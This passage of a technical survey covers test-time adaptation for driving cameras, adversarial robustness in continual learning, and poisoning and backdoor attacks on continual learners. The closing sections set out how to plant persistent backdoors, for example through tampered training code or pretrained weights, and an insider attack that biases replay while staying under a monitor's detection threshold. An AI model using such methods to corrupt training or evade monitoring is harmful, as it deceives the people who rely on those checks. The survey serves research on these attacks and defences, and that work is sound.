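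Wang and colleagues tested CoTTA on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, one after another at full severity, with no signal when the corruption changed. The source network's error was 43.5%. New normalisation statistics lowered it to 20.4%, and Tent did no better, at 20.7%. The averaged teacher alone gave 18.3%, adding the altered copies reduced that to 17.4%, and adding random restoration reduced it to 16.2%. On the harder CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last, while CoTTA's averaged 32.5%. The gap was smaller on ImageNet-C, where CoTTA's error was 63.0% and Tent's was 66.5%.

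They also set up a driving test that became a standard benchmark. They took SegFormer, a transformer trained to label the pixels of clear-weather street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and ran it on unlabelled images from ACDC, the Swiss collection of bad-weather scenes. The test used 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, one at a time, and repeated the whole sequence ten times. The scores below are the usual measure of overlap between predicted and true regions.

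| | Fog, round 1 | Fog, round 10 | Night, round 1 | Night, round 10 | Average, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1% | 69.1% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 56.7% |
| Tent | 69.0% | 61.8% | 40.2% | 29.8% | 52.3% |
| CoTTA | 70.9% | 70.8% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 58.6% |

CoTTA was stable, but it improved on the source model by only 1.9 points, and by less than one point at night. Nine repetitions of the same scenes brought no further gain. The sequence never returned to clear weather, so the experiment did not test whether the model had kept its original ability.

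### The comparison in 2026

By July 2026 dozens of methods had followed. Maharana and colleagues collected the methods' results on the standard benchmarks. The table adds three of the newer methods. RMT, a variant of the averaged teacher, uses a training error that is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. VDP freezes the network and learns a small pattern to add to the input image. For each image, Hybrid-TTA selects how to fine-tune the network. The first three columns give error, so lower is better, but higher is better for ACDC.

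| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 46.5% | 82.0% | 56.7% |
| New normalisation statistics | 20.4% | 35.8% | 65.2% | 55.3% |
| Tent | 20.7% | 34.2% | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| EATA | 17.8% | 31.8% | 58.8% | – |
| SAR | 20.3% | 32.5% | 57.2% | – |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 30.5% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| RMT | 13.9% | 29.4% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| VDP | 14.0% | 28.5% | – | – |
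| Hybrid-TTA | – | – | – | 62.2% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the figures come from different publications. CoTTA's error on ImageNet-C is 56.2% here but 63.0% in its own paper. Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C is 34.2% here but 60.9% in the CoTTA paper, a gap larger than any between the adaptation methods in that column. The general pattern is more reliable. Nearly any adaptation helps a lot on artificial corruptions, but on real driving scenes the best method gained only 5.5 points and the simplest ones made results worse.

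Maharana and colleagues attribute the failure of Tent and new batch statistics on ACDC to the model, SegFormer, which mostly uses layer normalisation. This explains why new batch statistics help little, but it can't fully explain Tent's failure, because in the SAR experiments Tent raised a layer-normalised transformer's accuracy from 29.9% to more than 47% on two of the three difficult streams.

Night remained the hardest condition. Hybrid-TTA scored 45.5% at night, about five points above the unadapted model. Overall, adapting on the road still scores well below methods that train on unlabelled bad-weather images before release, such as ICM, though ICM uses a stronger network. Adapting on the road is a poor substitute for these methods if a manufacturer can collect such images in advance.

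### Single frames and similar frames

Many corruption benchmarks supply shuffled images in batches of 200, whereas a driving camera produces one frame at a time, each similar to the one before.

When frames arrive one at a time, the EATA paper suggested keeping a sliding window of recent images and normalising each new one together with them. On severe Gaussian noise, the source network classified 2.2% of images correctly, and Tent with single images 0.1%. With a window of 64 images, Tent reached 29.5% and EATA's filtering method 32.4%. However, the test images were shuffled, whereas 64 consecutive video frames may show little more than the same few cars.

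Such a window distorts the statistics. Suppose the channel in the fog example responds to cars with a value of 14 and to everything else with a value of 6. In a batch that contains only cars, the mean is 14, so normalisation turns every car's value into zero, removing the signal that identified it as a car. Entropy minimisation can then increase the error by favouring whichever class dominates the batch.

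NOTE (2022) avoids this by calculating statistics for each image separately. RoTTA (2023) keeps a small memory with a balanced mix of predicted classes and adapts to that instead of the latest frames. Its benchmark varies both the weather and how strongly each batch favours a few classes. The balance depends on the model's own labels, so a pedestrian mistaken for a pole would be stored as a pole. AR-TTA (2023) combines an averaged teacher with replayed examples, which it blends with the new images. This gives the network a steadier reference, but the car needs access to stored data that most of these methods assume it doesn't have.

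### Object detection and vision-language models

An object detector has to find objects as well as classify them. New normalisation statistics can help with both, since they don't depend on predictions. Minimising entropy is less suitable. It can raise a detector's confidence that a box contains a pedestrian, but if the detector missed the pedestrian, there is no box or prediction to learn from. Confidence filters would have the same problem, because they select objects that the detector already identifies with high confidence. Maharana and colleagues compare results for classification and segmentation only, so their rankings may not hold for detectors.

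Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images paired with text. They classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. These models can be too large to retrain during use, so several methods leave their weights unchanged.

TDA, from 2024, adds two caches to CLIP. One stores confident predictions for each class, and new images that resemble a stored example get a higher score for that example's class. The other stores uncertain cases and uses them to lower the scores of unlikely classes. TDA calculates no gradients, so it needs much less computation than retraining. Other methods adapt learned prompts instead. DPCore, for example, keeps a changing collection of prompts for the different conditions it encounters, which helps if fog returns after a week of sun.

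Emptying the cache or removing the prompts restores the source model exactly, so neither approach can permanently erase what the model had learned. During use, however, a confident mistake in the cache can still make later predictions worse, and Maharana and colleagues warn that prompts can fit one condition too closely and work badly in the next.

### A robustly trained model that stays fixed

A manufacturer could instead make the model more robust before release and never update it. Adversarial noise training does this by training a network on noise chosen to cause mistakes. It had an error of 50.2% on ImageNet-C, compared with Tent's 44.0%. Adding training images in varied artistic styles reduced the error to 47.4%. The fixed model was better than Tent only on noise, the corruption it was trained to handle. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites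 evidence that training on Gaussian noise makes networks worse at handling fog and low contrast.

The two approaches can also work together. When Schneider and colleagues updated the normalisation statistics of the most robust ResNet-50 they tested, its mean corruption error fell from 53.6% to 45.4%. The benefit disappeared for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The error of a smaller one barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and the error of the largest rose slightly, from 45.7% to 47.3%.

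So the case for adaptation is strongest when the source model was trained on images with little variety and the new condition lasts long enough to supply many different images. A fixed model doesn't need those new images, and it always gives the same output for the same frame, so its errors are easier to reproduce and its release tests are more reliable. The large pretrained network had almost the same corruption error without adaptation as the best adapted ResNet-50, but it takes far more computation to run.

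## From 2020: whether adversarial robustness survives new learning

Test-time adaptation is mostly meant to improve corruption robustness, whereas engineers usually train for adversarial robustness before release. If the model later learns new classes, it can lose its adversarial robustness while its accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. The attacks in this section are all evasion attacks, which don't change the training data.

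### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the standard defence, a network learns from images altered to fool it. Mądry and colleagues, who established projected gradient descent (PGD) as a test, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For each image $x$ with label $y$, the inner part finds the change $\delta$ that raises the error $L$ most without altering any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average of this worst-case error. In practice, each training step runs a short PGD search on every image in the batch, then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. Researchers usually give $\varepsilon$ in units of 1/255 of the brightness range, and 8/255 is a common choice for small colour photographs.

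### Robustness lost without any loss of accuracy

The two-weight model used earlier to explain forgetting can also lose robustness. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, and task B has the input (1, 0) and the target −0.5. Suppose an output above 0.25 means class A and anything lower means class B. An attacker who can change each number in the input by 0.4 can move the output by up to 0.4 times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

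| Weights | A, clean | A, attacked | B, clean | B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), after training on A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.9 (wrong) |
| (−0.5, 1.5), fits both targets exactly | 1 | 0.2 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.3 (wrong) |
| (0, 0.5), fits neither target exactly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

Replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with the full importance matrix both led to the weights (−0.5, 1.5). These leave the clean output on A unchanged, which is why they seemed ideal, but the attack now succeeds. The diagonal version of EWC ended up at (0, 0.5), which misses both targets but classifies both inputs correctly even under attack. Adversarial training measures the error after the attack, so it penalises the steeper solution, (−0.5, 1.5).

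In a deep network, new training can move a decision boundary closer to old images, so that a smaller change to an image pushes it across. It can also make the error rise more sharply as those images are altered. Accuracy on clean test images may not show either effect. Measuring robustness on new classes does little to detect the problem, since the network has just trained on those classes. Robustness on any class also does not guarantee protection against a new kind of attack, such as slightly warping the image instead of changing its brightness.

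In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2022) tested continual learning methods that had no defence against attacks. On handwritten digits learned in stages, iCaRL's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 3.7% under PGD. EWC's fell from 78.6% to 4.4% in a test with two groups of digits. The captions label the lower figures as reductions, but they fit the paper's conclusions only as remaining accuracy. Khan and colleagues also found that older tasks were easier to attack than recent ones. Ordinary networks without adversarial training are also easy to fool, so these results can't show how much of the weakness came from learning in stages.

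### Preserving robustness on old classes

Replay can help if the stored examples include images near a decision boundary. Task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA), which Bai and colleagues proposed in 2023, stores images that the network misclassifies after a PGD attack. It then blends stored images from different tasks during new training, so it requires keeping old data.

Distillation can preserve robustness if the new network copies more than the old network's outputs on clean images. Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* that the flat regions of low error that adversarial training produces disappear as a network learns new classes. Their method, FLAIR, trains the new network to reproduce how much the old network's output changed between a clean image and its attacked version. It also separates the outputs for old and new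 classes to reduce the conflict between distillation and new learning, and it adds varied copies of the training images.

Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, restrict the updates instead. Their double gradient projection (DGP) extends gradient projection memory (GPM), an earlier method against forgetting. If $X$ contains a layer's inputs for old images and $\Delta W$ is the change in that layer's weights, GPM aims for

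$$X\,\Delta W=0$$

so that the layer's output for old images stays the same. DGP adds a condition on how sensitive the layer's inputs are to the pixels $x$:

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial x}\,\Delta W=0$$

Together, the conditions preserve the old outputs and how they respond to small pixel changes. Meeting them exactly would leave little room for learning, so both methods store only the most important directions for old tasks and remove the part of each new update that lies along them.

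In the two-weight model, the change from (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5) is (−1, 1). Multiplying it by A's input (1, 1) gives zero, so GPM would allow it. DGP's extra condition would forbid every update, including this one, because in a one-layer model the weights are the sensitivities. The same problem affects the first layer of a deep network, so Ru and colleagues give each task its own first layer. The system must therefore know which task an image belongs to.

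To save computation, they also preserve only the sum of the sensitivities over all pixels. In the example, that sum is 1 both before and after the harmful update, so this shortcut would not prevent that update. They found the shortcut good enough in their experiments.

Their main test used ten shuffled-digit tasks, like those in the original EWC experiments. All the networks were trained with a penalty on how fast the error changes as the pixels change, an alternative to adversarial training that takes less compute. The attack was AutoAttack, which combines four searches and succeeds if any of them fools the network. The perturbation limit was 20/255. The figures are averages over the ten tasks, and those for "when learned" are the final accuracy plus the reported forgetting.

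| Method | Clean, when learned | Clean, at the end | Attacked, when learned | Attacked, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 96% | 37% | 82% | 14% |
| EWC | 96% | 85% | 82% | 39% |
| GEM | 97% | 96% | 78% | 12% |
| GPM | 98% | 97% | 80% | 70% |
| DGP | 99% | 98% | 83% | 82% |

GEM, which uses stored examples to check each update, lost one point of clean accuracy and almost all its robustness. This loss would not have shown up under PGD, a weaker test, where the same network still scored 75.5% even though the limit on pixel changes was twice as large.

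DGP's lead was much smaller on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from about 47% to 37% with DGP and from 46% to 34% with GPM. The attack could change each pixel by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Ru and colleagues chose the lower limit because stronger attacks removed most of the robustness after two or three new tasks, whatever the method.

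DGP's effect on clean accuracy in this test is unclear. The table lists clean accuracy as 48.0% for DGP and 53.7% for GPM, but as labelled it also shows networks doing better on attacked images than on clean ones. If two of its columns are swapped, clean accuracy is 67.2% for DGP and 58.2% for GPM.

### SHIELD's hypernetwork and guaranteed bounds

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns a short learned code for each task into a classifier for that task. While the hypernetwork learns a new task, a penalty that requires no old images keeps the classifiers it produces from old codes close to their previous versions.

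For robustness, SHIELD calculates what any permitted attack could do, instead of searching for a harmful one. It represents all the permitted versions of an image as a box with centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns this into

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the weights without their minus signs. With the weights (−0.5, 1.5), the box around A's input has a half-width of 0.4. The output then has centre 1 and half-width 0.8, so it must lie between 0.2 and 1.8.

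Training uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, no attack within the limit can succeed. In a deep network, the calculated range of scores may be much wider than the true one, so the method can fail to certify an image that is safe.

Krukowski and colleagues state that a guarantee survives an update if the outputs for an image change by no more than half the guaranteed margin. This limit has to hold throughout the box, not just for the clean image, because an update can lower the worst-case output without changing the clean one. In the two-weight model, the worst-case output on A falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while the clean output stays at 1.

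On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, SHIELD finished with 64.2% accuracy on clean images and 60.9% under AutoAttack, compared with DGP's 36.6% under attack. On ten tasks from miniImageNet, each with five classes of photographs, SHIELD scored 59.5% on clean images and 56.2% under attack, compared with DGP's 44.8% and 32.1%. Krukowski and colleagues took the DGP figures from Ru and colleagues' paper and used modified networks for SHIELD, so the learning method may not explain the whole difference. Both methods were given the task's identity at test time. SHIELD's AutoAttack results are averages of only two runs.

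SHIELD also lost clean accuracy on earlier tasks, by an average of 16 points on miniImageNet and 34 on CIFAR-100. The reported CIFAR-100 figures for a variant that also trains on blends of two images are a final accuracy of 67.5% and an average drop of 41 points. These can't both be right, because together they imply an accuracy above 100% when the tasks were new.

A one-step attack cut SHIELD's CIFAR-100 accuracy to 45.4%, a lower figure than under AutoAttack. Krukowski and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the attack's size and the size used in training. If so, the network's robustness may drop quickly beyond the attack size it was trained on.

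### Learning to resist new kinds of attack

A defender may also have to update a model because someone has invented a new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The training images stayed the same, so the network had no new classes to learn, but it could still forget how to resist earlier attacks.

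The network was first adversarially trained against changes of limited total size, measured as the distance between the original and altered images. It was then trained against small warps, changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and colour shifts, in that order. Each update took ten passes over the training images. When updates used only the newest attack, training against warps cut accuracy against the first attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. The next update, against per-pixel changes, cut accuracy against warps from 54.5% to 11.2%.

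To reduce this forgetting, Dai and colleagues penalise the distance between a network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. They prove that, with high probability, the gap between the errors under two attacks satisfies

$$L_1-L_2\le M(\bar d_1+\bar d_2)+D$$

where $\bar d_1$ and $\bar d_2$ are the average distances by which each attack can move the outputs in the worst case. $M$ limits how fast the error changes with the outputs, and $D$ allows for testing on a limited sample. If neither attack can move the outputs far, a network that resists one can't do much worse against the other.

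With the penalty, the first update cut accuracy against the original attack only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The table compares the networks before any updates and after all three. Replay means that updates also include earlier attacks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | Original attack | Warps | All four attacks |
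|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, before updates | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| No penalty, newest attack only | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| No penalty, with replay | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| Penalty, before updates | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 31.3% |
| Penalty, newest attack only | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 19.2% |
| Penalty, with replay | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 34.9% |

The network that started with the penalty resisted all four attacks on 31.3% of images when it had trained against only one of them. Updating it on only the newest attack each time reduced this to 19.2%, so leaving it unchanged would have been safer. Three updates with replay raised the score by only 3.6 points. Clean accuracy would have been a poor guide to robustness. It was highest for the network that had never been updated and had almost no resistance to warps, followed by the two networks that had trained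 without replay and forgotten the most.

Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image scored 37.4% but took 61 hours, compared with 27 hours for the penalty and replay. The faster method had better average accuracy over the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but training from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 and a set of larger photographs.

Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the worst-case changes in the penalty with random noise, which takes less computation. The noise helped in the initial training, but using it during updates often made the network less robust.

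### Attacks made with an older version

Someone who copied a driving camera's weights on release day could use that copy to prepare attacks on later versions. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) tested this with networks that learned CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Kim and Lee altered images by at most 8/255 to fool an earlier version, then counted how often the same images fooled the final network. They included only images that the final network classified correctly before the attack.

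For iCaRL, PGD attacks made with the first version succeeded against the final version 70% of the time, compared with 89% for attacks made with the final version itself. For GDumb, the figures were 71% and 94%. GDumb trains a new network at each stage, so inherited weights can't be the only reason attacks carry over.

Kim and Lee found that attacks worked better between more similar versions. Similarity is the same in both directions, though, so it can't explain why success also depended on which of the two versions the attack was made with. On handwritten digits, attacks from iCaRL's fourth version fooled the fifth 94% of the time, compared with 84% in the other direction. The error also became steeper around test images as the networks learned more classes, which would make later versions easier to fool. TABA and FLAIR reduced the success of these attacks, but one-step attacks made with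 the ninth version still fooled the final one nearly half the time.

Kim and Lee counted any wrong answer as a success, but it is harder to make a network give one particular wrong answer after several updates. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that most existing attacks of this sort soon stopped working as CIFAR-100 networks learned more classes. It introduced a longer-lasting attack that uses a vision-language model to make the altered images resemble the target class in general, instead of exploiting details of one network.

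Their attack succeeded 50.1% of the time on average across ten stages and nine learning methods, compared with 21.6% for a standard gradient-based attack. These averages include the first version, which the attacker knew. The limit was 32/255, four times Kim and Lee's. In a separate test with one target class, halving the limit reduced the success rate from 77% to 54%.

The attack worked 9.4% of the time on networks with no protection against forgetting, which had already lost most of their ability to classify old images. It worked 85.3% of the time on PODNet, a distillation method. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate against iCaRL from 71.0% to 41.3%, but also reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.3% to 61.6%.

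### Whether accuracy and robustness can improve together

Ru and colleagues suspect that methods against forgetting conflict with adversarial defences. For example, EWC's penalty and the penalty on pixel sensitivity may push the weights in different directions. Their shuffled-digit results only partly support this. Synaptic Intelligence did no better than a network with no protection, but EWC greatly improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. GEM preserved clean accuracy but not robustness, and DGP did best on both.

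Ru and colleagues, who developed DGP, found that every method they tested for preventing forgetting on CIFAR-100 left the network at least as robust under AutoAttack as using no such method. Krukowski and colleagues write that DGP's developers found its projections made networks more vulnerable, but these results suggest otherwise. The tests therefore provide little evidence that preventing forgetting generally weakens robustness. A method that preserves only the answers on clean images may fail to protect robustness without itself weakening it.

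A language-model experiment from June 2026 suggests that adversarial training can itself reduce forgetting. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, taught a model with about three billion parameters six text tasks in sequence, including classifying emotions and summarising news. They trained only small low-rank corrections to its weights. Their method, AdvCL, makes small changes to the lists of numbers that represent the words, and has three parts:

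- It trains on the changes that increase the error most, as in adversarial training.
- It trains on changes that move new examples closer to the average representation of the previous task.
- It penalises representations that become too similar to the current task's average.

Compared with ordinary sequential training, AdvCL raised the average score on unaltered text from 55.2 to 56.6 and reduced forgetting from 3.4 points to 1.5. Averaged over five kinds of attack, the score rose from 37.5 to 44.2 and forgetting fell from 8.8 points to 2.8. The scores combine accuracy on the classification tasks with word overlap on the writing tasks.

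Most of the improvement under attack came from the adversarial training, which reached 43.2 on its own. The penalty on similarity slightly worsened performance under attack when used alone. Together, the three parts increased computation by about 37.5%.

With only 200 test examples per task, the 1.4-point gain on unaltered text could be due to chance. The 6.7-point gain under attack is less likely to be due to chance, but the five attacks included random noise and a one-step method, which are much weaker tests than AutoAttack.

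## From 2020: poisoning and backdoors in labelled continual learning

A manufacturer might buy labelled fog images for its driving cameras from one contractor and night images from another, and train the network on each delivery in turn. Each delivery gives someone a chance to insert poisoned images. These can make up most of the training data for a whole stage, whereas in a single training run they would be mixed with all the other images. Poisoned night images can also damage what the network learned about fog. If the manufacturer has deleted the fog images, it can't repair the damage by retraining on them and may not be able to measure it.

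Methods that prevent forgetting may also preserve what a model learned from poisoned data. For example, the penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls important weights back towards the values they had after the previous task, even if that task's data were poisoned.

### Triggers that looked like forgetting

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) attacked EWC on five handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. From the second task on, the attacker put a small grey square in the corner of 1% of the training images and labelled those images as zeros. The attack required access to the training data but not to the network.

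Without the attack, the network finished with 97.8% accuracy on the first task. After the attack, accuracy was 98.0% on ordinary test images but 68.6% when half of them carried the square, which implies about 39% on the images with the square. When the attacker poisoned only the last task, accuracy on images with the square was still about 85%.

The network could still read ordinary digits as well as before. It had learned a backdoor, which the attacker can exploit only by putting the trigger on an image. Umer and colleagues nevertheless call this forgetting.

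Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, replaced the square with a frame invisible to people, made by brightening black pixels around the digit by 3% of the full range. They again poisoned 1% of the training data in every task after the first. Each task used digits rotated by a different angle. The table shows final accuracy on the first task.

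| Method | No attack | Attack, with the frame on every test digit except zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88.2% | 9.7% |
| Online EWC | 87.1% | 9.7% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 88.3% | 11.1% |
| Generative replay | 95.5% | 11.6% |
| Generative replay with distillation | 96.8% | 10.5% |

About a tenth of the test images were zeros, so a score near 10% means the network classified almost every framed digit as a zero. Attacking generative replay required more access because the generator kept supplying clean copies of images from the first task. To counter them, the attacker added framed, mislabelled images from that task to the training data for later tasks.

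Both papers argue that protection against forgetting helps the attacker by preserving the false association. The experiments don't test that claim. The attacker always poisoned the last task before the test, so there was no later training on clean data that could have erased the backdoor.

### Forgetting without a trigger

In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022), Li and Ditzler lowered accuracy on ordinary images from an old task by altering images from the new task without changing their correct labels. A cruder attack would add old images with wrong labels to the new training data, but an engineer checking a delivery of night images would notice clear-day images among them.

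Their method first calculates the gradient $g_{\text{wrong}}$ that mislabelled old images would produce. It then adjusts the new images $X'$, within a limit on how far any pixel may change, so that their gradient points in as similar a direction as possible:

$$\max_{X'}\;\frac{g(X')\cdot g_{\text{wrong}}}{\lVert g(X')\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{wrong}}\rVert}$$

The two-weight model from earlier sections can illustrate this. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, task B has the input (1, 0) and the target −0.5, and training starts from the weights (0.5, 0.5). Giving A the false target 0 would produce the gradient (1, 1). B's own gradient is (1, 0), and the similarity between the two is 0.71 on this measure. If the attacker changes B's input to (1, 0.4), B's gradient becomes (1.2, 0.48) and the similarity rises to 0.92.

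| Input used to train on B | Final weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on the original B (target −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), unaltered | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0.4), altered | (−0.53, 0.09) | −0.45 | −0.53 |

The altered input increases the damage to A by almost half, while B is still nearly right, so someone testing only the new task would see little wrong.

In the experiments, the attacker had the network's weights after every task, the new data and images from the old task, but not the importance values that EWC uses. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range. One test used three tasks in sequence (digits, clothing and Japanese characters), and the other used rotated digits. The table gives final accuracy on clean images from the first task.

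| Tasks and method | No attack | 15% of later images altered | Mislabelled old images added (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three datasets, EWC | 66.7% | 53.3% | 4.8% |
| Three datasets, Online EWC | 69.4% | 55.1% | 2.6% |
| Three datasets, Synaptic Intelligence | 66.0% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Rotated digits, EWC | 73.2% | 66.5% | 34.0% |
| Rotated digits, Online EWC | 67.5% | 59.1% | 25.0% |
| Rotated digits, Synaptic Intelligence | 59.0% | 48.6% | 27.0% |

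On the three datasets, accuracy on the later tasks changed by no more than two points. But the poison lost most of its effect when it was made inconspicuous. The altered images removed 11 to 14 points on these datasets, while the crude method removed more than 60.

BrainWash (Abbasi and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need any old images. The attacker recovers information about the old tasks from the trained network itself, then makes small changes to the new task's images. In the "reckless" version, the attacker aims only to cause forgetting, while in the "cautious" version, the attacker also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani note in *Amnesia* (2026) that BrainWash is particularly harmful to EWC. Deleting old data therefore doesn't prevent an attack on old knowledge if the attacker has the weights, though a contractor who only supplies images normally wouldn't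 have them.

### Turning generative replay against itself

In generative replay, a second network, the generator, produces imitations of old images for the classifier to practise on. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes a way to make those imitations harmful. The attacker can change the current task's data but can't see the classifier, the generator or the replayed images, so they train stand-ins for both networks to design the poison.

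The attack works in stages:

1. The attacker adds a faint trigger to some images and gives them wrong labels. Every trigger is different and depends on the image. Other images get a trigger made for a different image but keep their correct labels, so that only a matching trigger causes an error.
2. The classifier learns to make mistakes when it sees a matching trigger. It still classifies ordinary images correctly, so tests on the current task look normal.
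3. The generator learns from the same data. It fails to reproduce most of the triggers, because they vary too much, but it keeps the wrong labels.
4. During the next task, the classifier trains on generated images that have wrong labels and no trigger. It begins to misclassify ordinary images of the old task.

On digits that arrived in pairs, a poisoned network still reached nearly 100% accuracy on each new pair, but its accuracy on earlier pairs fell to around 25%. In that test, 25% of the training images had a trigger and a wrong label, and 15% had a mismatched trigger and the correct label. With 5% of each, accuracy on earlier pairs stayed above 70%. But the same 5% shares cut accuracy from 90% to 35% when the stand-in classifier had a different design from the real one. The difference in design should have made the attack harder, so the effect of small amounts of poison is uncertain.

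On CIFAR-10, old-task accuracy fell to zero. Generative replay had prevented only part of the forgetting there even without an attack.

Kang and colleagues checked whether the generator lost the triggers. When 90% of its training images carried image-dependent triggers, only about 40% of its output did. A plain white square in the corner appeared in the output almost as often as in the training images, so it would have left a backdoor instead of causing forgetting.

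The attack also relies on the generator learning labels together with images. In the version of generative replay described earlier, the old classifier labels the generated images instead. It would probably label many of them correctly, since it errs only when a trigger is present, but Kang and colleagues did not test that version.

### Choosing what the network rehearses

Replaying stored images avoids the generator's errors, but someone has to decide which images to replay. In Amnesia, an attack that Sharshar and colleagues published in June 2026, an insider makes that choice but can't change the images, the labels, the network or the number of images replayed. A monitor also checks that the mix of classes stays close to normal.

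Let $p_{0,c}$ be the normal share of replay for class $c$, $p_c$ the share the insider chooses, and $u_c$ a score for how harmful it is to replay that class more. The score can come from records that the training system already keeps, such as its recent average error on each class. The insider solves

$$\max_p\;\sum_c u_c\,p_c\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(p,p_0)\le\delta$$

where $D$ is the monitor's measure of the difference between the two mixes, and $\delta$ is the largest difference it allows. Since the total is fixed, every extra replay of one class takes a replay away from another.

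The choice of measure matters. Suppose ten classes normally get 10% each, and the monitor uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. A limit of 0.1 may sound strict, but it lets the insider double one class's share and stop replaying another entirely. The other version of the attack assumes that the monitor uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure based on the ratios between the shares. The best choice is then

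$$p_c\propto p_{0,c}\,e^{\eta u_c}$$

where $\eta$ is set to use up the allowance. This spreads the change over all the classes and never reduces a share to zero.

Sharshar and colleagues tested both versions of the attack against four replay methods, including DER++, a variant of Dark Experience Replay. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and CORe50, a collection of everyday objects. The attack consistently lowered final accuracy and increased forgetting. The total-variation version did more damage, but limits on individual classes made it easier to detect. The other version mostly went undetected, even when the monitor averaged over many batches.

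Clean data is therefore not enough to make replay safe. However, the attack requires a compromised replay service and can't be used on systems that store no old examples.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested whether a backdoor survives when the network goes on to learn clean tasks, a question Umer and colleagues had left open. They planted three standard backdoors while a network learned its first two classes from CIFAR-10, then trained it on four more pairs of classes. The backdoors usually stopped working after two or three new tasks. In one example, a network had learned to classify dogs as cats when the image contained a trigger. Heat maps showed its response shifting from the trigger back to the dog's face as it learned more tasks.

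So ordinary forgetting offers some protection against backdoors. Guo and colleagues designed two attacks to get around it.

In the blind attack, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the training error, for example in a public software library. The attacker never sees the training data. The altered code adds triggers and wrong labels to a few images itself, and minimises

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda L_{\text{triggered}}$$

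while limiting how much the error on earlier tasks can rise. The manufacturer runs the same code for every task, so each round of training can renew the backdoor.

In the latent attack, the attacker controls the training of one task, perhaps by publishing a pretrained network that others download. All later training is clean, so the backdoor has to be in parts of the network that this training will change little. The attacker ranks parts of the network by their importance to the current task, using the same diagonal Fisher values as EWC, and builds the backdoor into most of the top 2%.

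This worked even for learners without an EWC-style penalty, because different tasks mostly relied on different units. In a network trained with A-GEM, a more efficient version of Gradient Episodic Memory, no two tasks shared more than 6.4% of their important units. While the network learned four more tasks, the weights of 200 units that mattered for the first task changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 random units. A backdoor placed in random units failed as soon as the second task began.

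The table shows the latent attack on a ResNet-18, with the backdoor planted in the first of the five CIFAR-10 tasks. The trigger was a black 4 × 4-pixel square on 5% of that task's images. Attack success is the share of images with the trigger to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 86% | 82% | 90% |
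| Synaptic Intelligence | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 88% | 83% | 90% |
| Context-dependent gating, which uses different units for each task | 86% | 78% | 82% |
| Generative replay | 64% | 63% | 89% |
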